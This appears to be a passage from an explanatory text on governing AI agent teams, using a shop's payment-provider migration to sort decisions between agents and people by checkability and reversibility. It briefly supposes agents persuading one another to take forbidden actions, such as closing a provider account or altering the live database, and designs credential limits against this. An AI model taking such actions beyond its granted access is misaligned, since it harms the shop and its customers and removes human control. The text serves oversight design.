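- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent.
- Under federated governance, several organisations run agents in a shared environment with agreed rules.
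- In open environments, agents meet through public infrastructure, and no central authority governs them all.

The payment team is under singular governance as long as the shop controls all its agents. The shop can stop any of them, change their access, and read their records. It would lose some of this control if the refund agent started negotiating with a support agent run by the new provider. The shop could still stop its own agent, but it could not inspect or correct the provider's. The two companies would need to agree beforehand on matters such as what an agent can promise.

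Reid and colleagues advise organisations to identify the setting first, then choose controls that work there, and decide on that basis whether to use the agents at all. The shop's self-directing team could move from one setting to another without anyone deciding that it should. A person should therefore decide whether the team may deal with agents outside the shop, even if the team decides everything else about how to divide the work.

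### Which payment decisions stay with people

The shop's owner can't approve every subtask in advance, because some don't exist yet. The owner can instead require approval for particular actions, regardless of the agent or subtask. The table applies the tests of checking and reversibility to the payment job.

| Decision | Can someone check and undo it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| How to divide the refund code | Tests can check it, and Git can restore the old version | Agents |
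| Whether to add a field to the order database | Tests can check it on a copy, but a mistake in the live database could affect new orders | Agents prepare the change, and a person approves it for the live shop |
| When to move real card details | Agents can rehearse with invented cards, but nobody can undo a leak | A person |
| When to delete the old provider's code | Git can restore it, but refunds may fail in the meantime | Agents, after a date that a person sets |
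| When to close the account with the old provider | The shop may not be able to reopen it | A person |
| Whether to keep the 60-day return period | No test can settle it | A person |

The original plan treated deleting the code as the last step, but closing the account with the old provider would be a worse mistake. The shop can restore deleted code in minutes, but without the account it may be unable to refund customers who paid through that provider. An owner who approved only a list of coding subtasks might never have considered the account.

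The scaffold has to enforce these limits. The agents' credentials should not allow them to close the account or change the live database, so that they cannot do either even if another agent persuades them to try. The shop should also name one person who is accountable for the whole job and receives the agents' questions.

Under these limits, the refund agent can still act as soon as it discovers the refund rule. It changes the plan and tests the new field on a copy of the database. It has to ask the owner before adding the field to the live shop, and explain why the field is needed. The owner then learns about the rule while the old account is still open.
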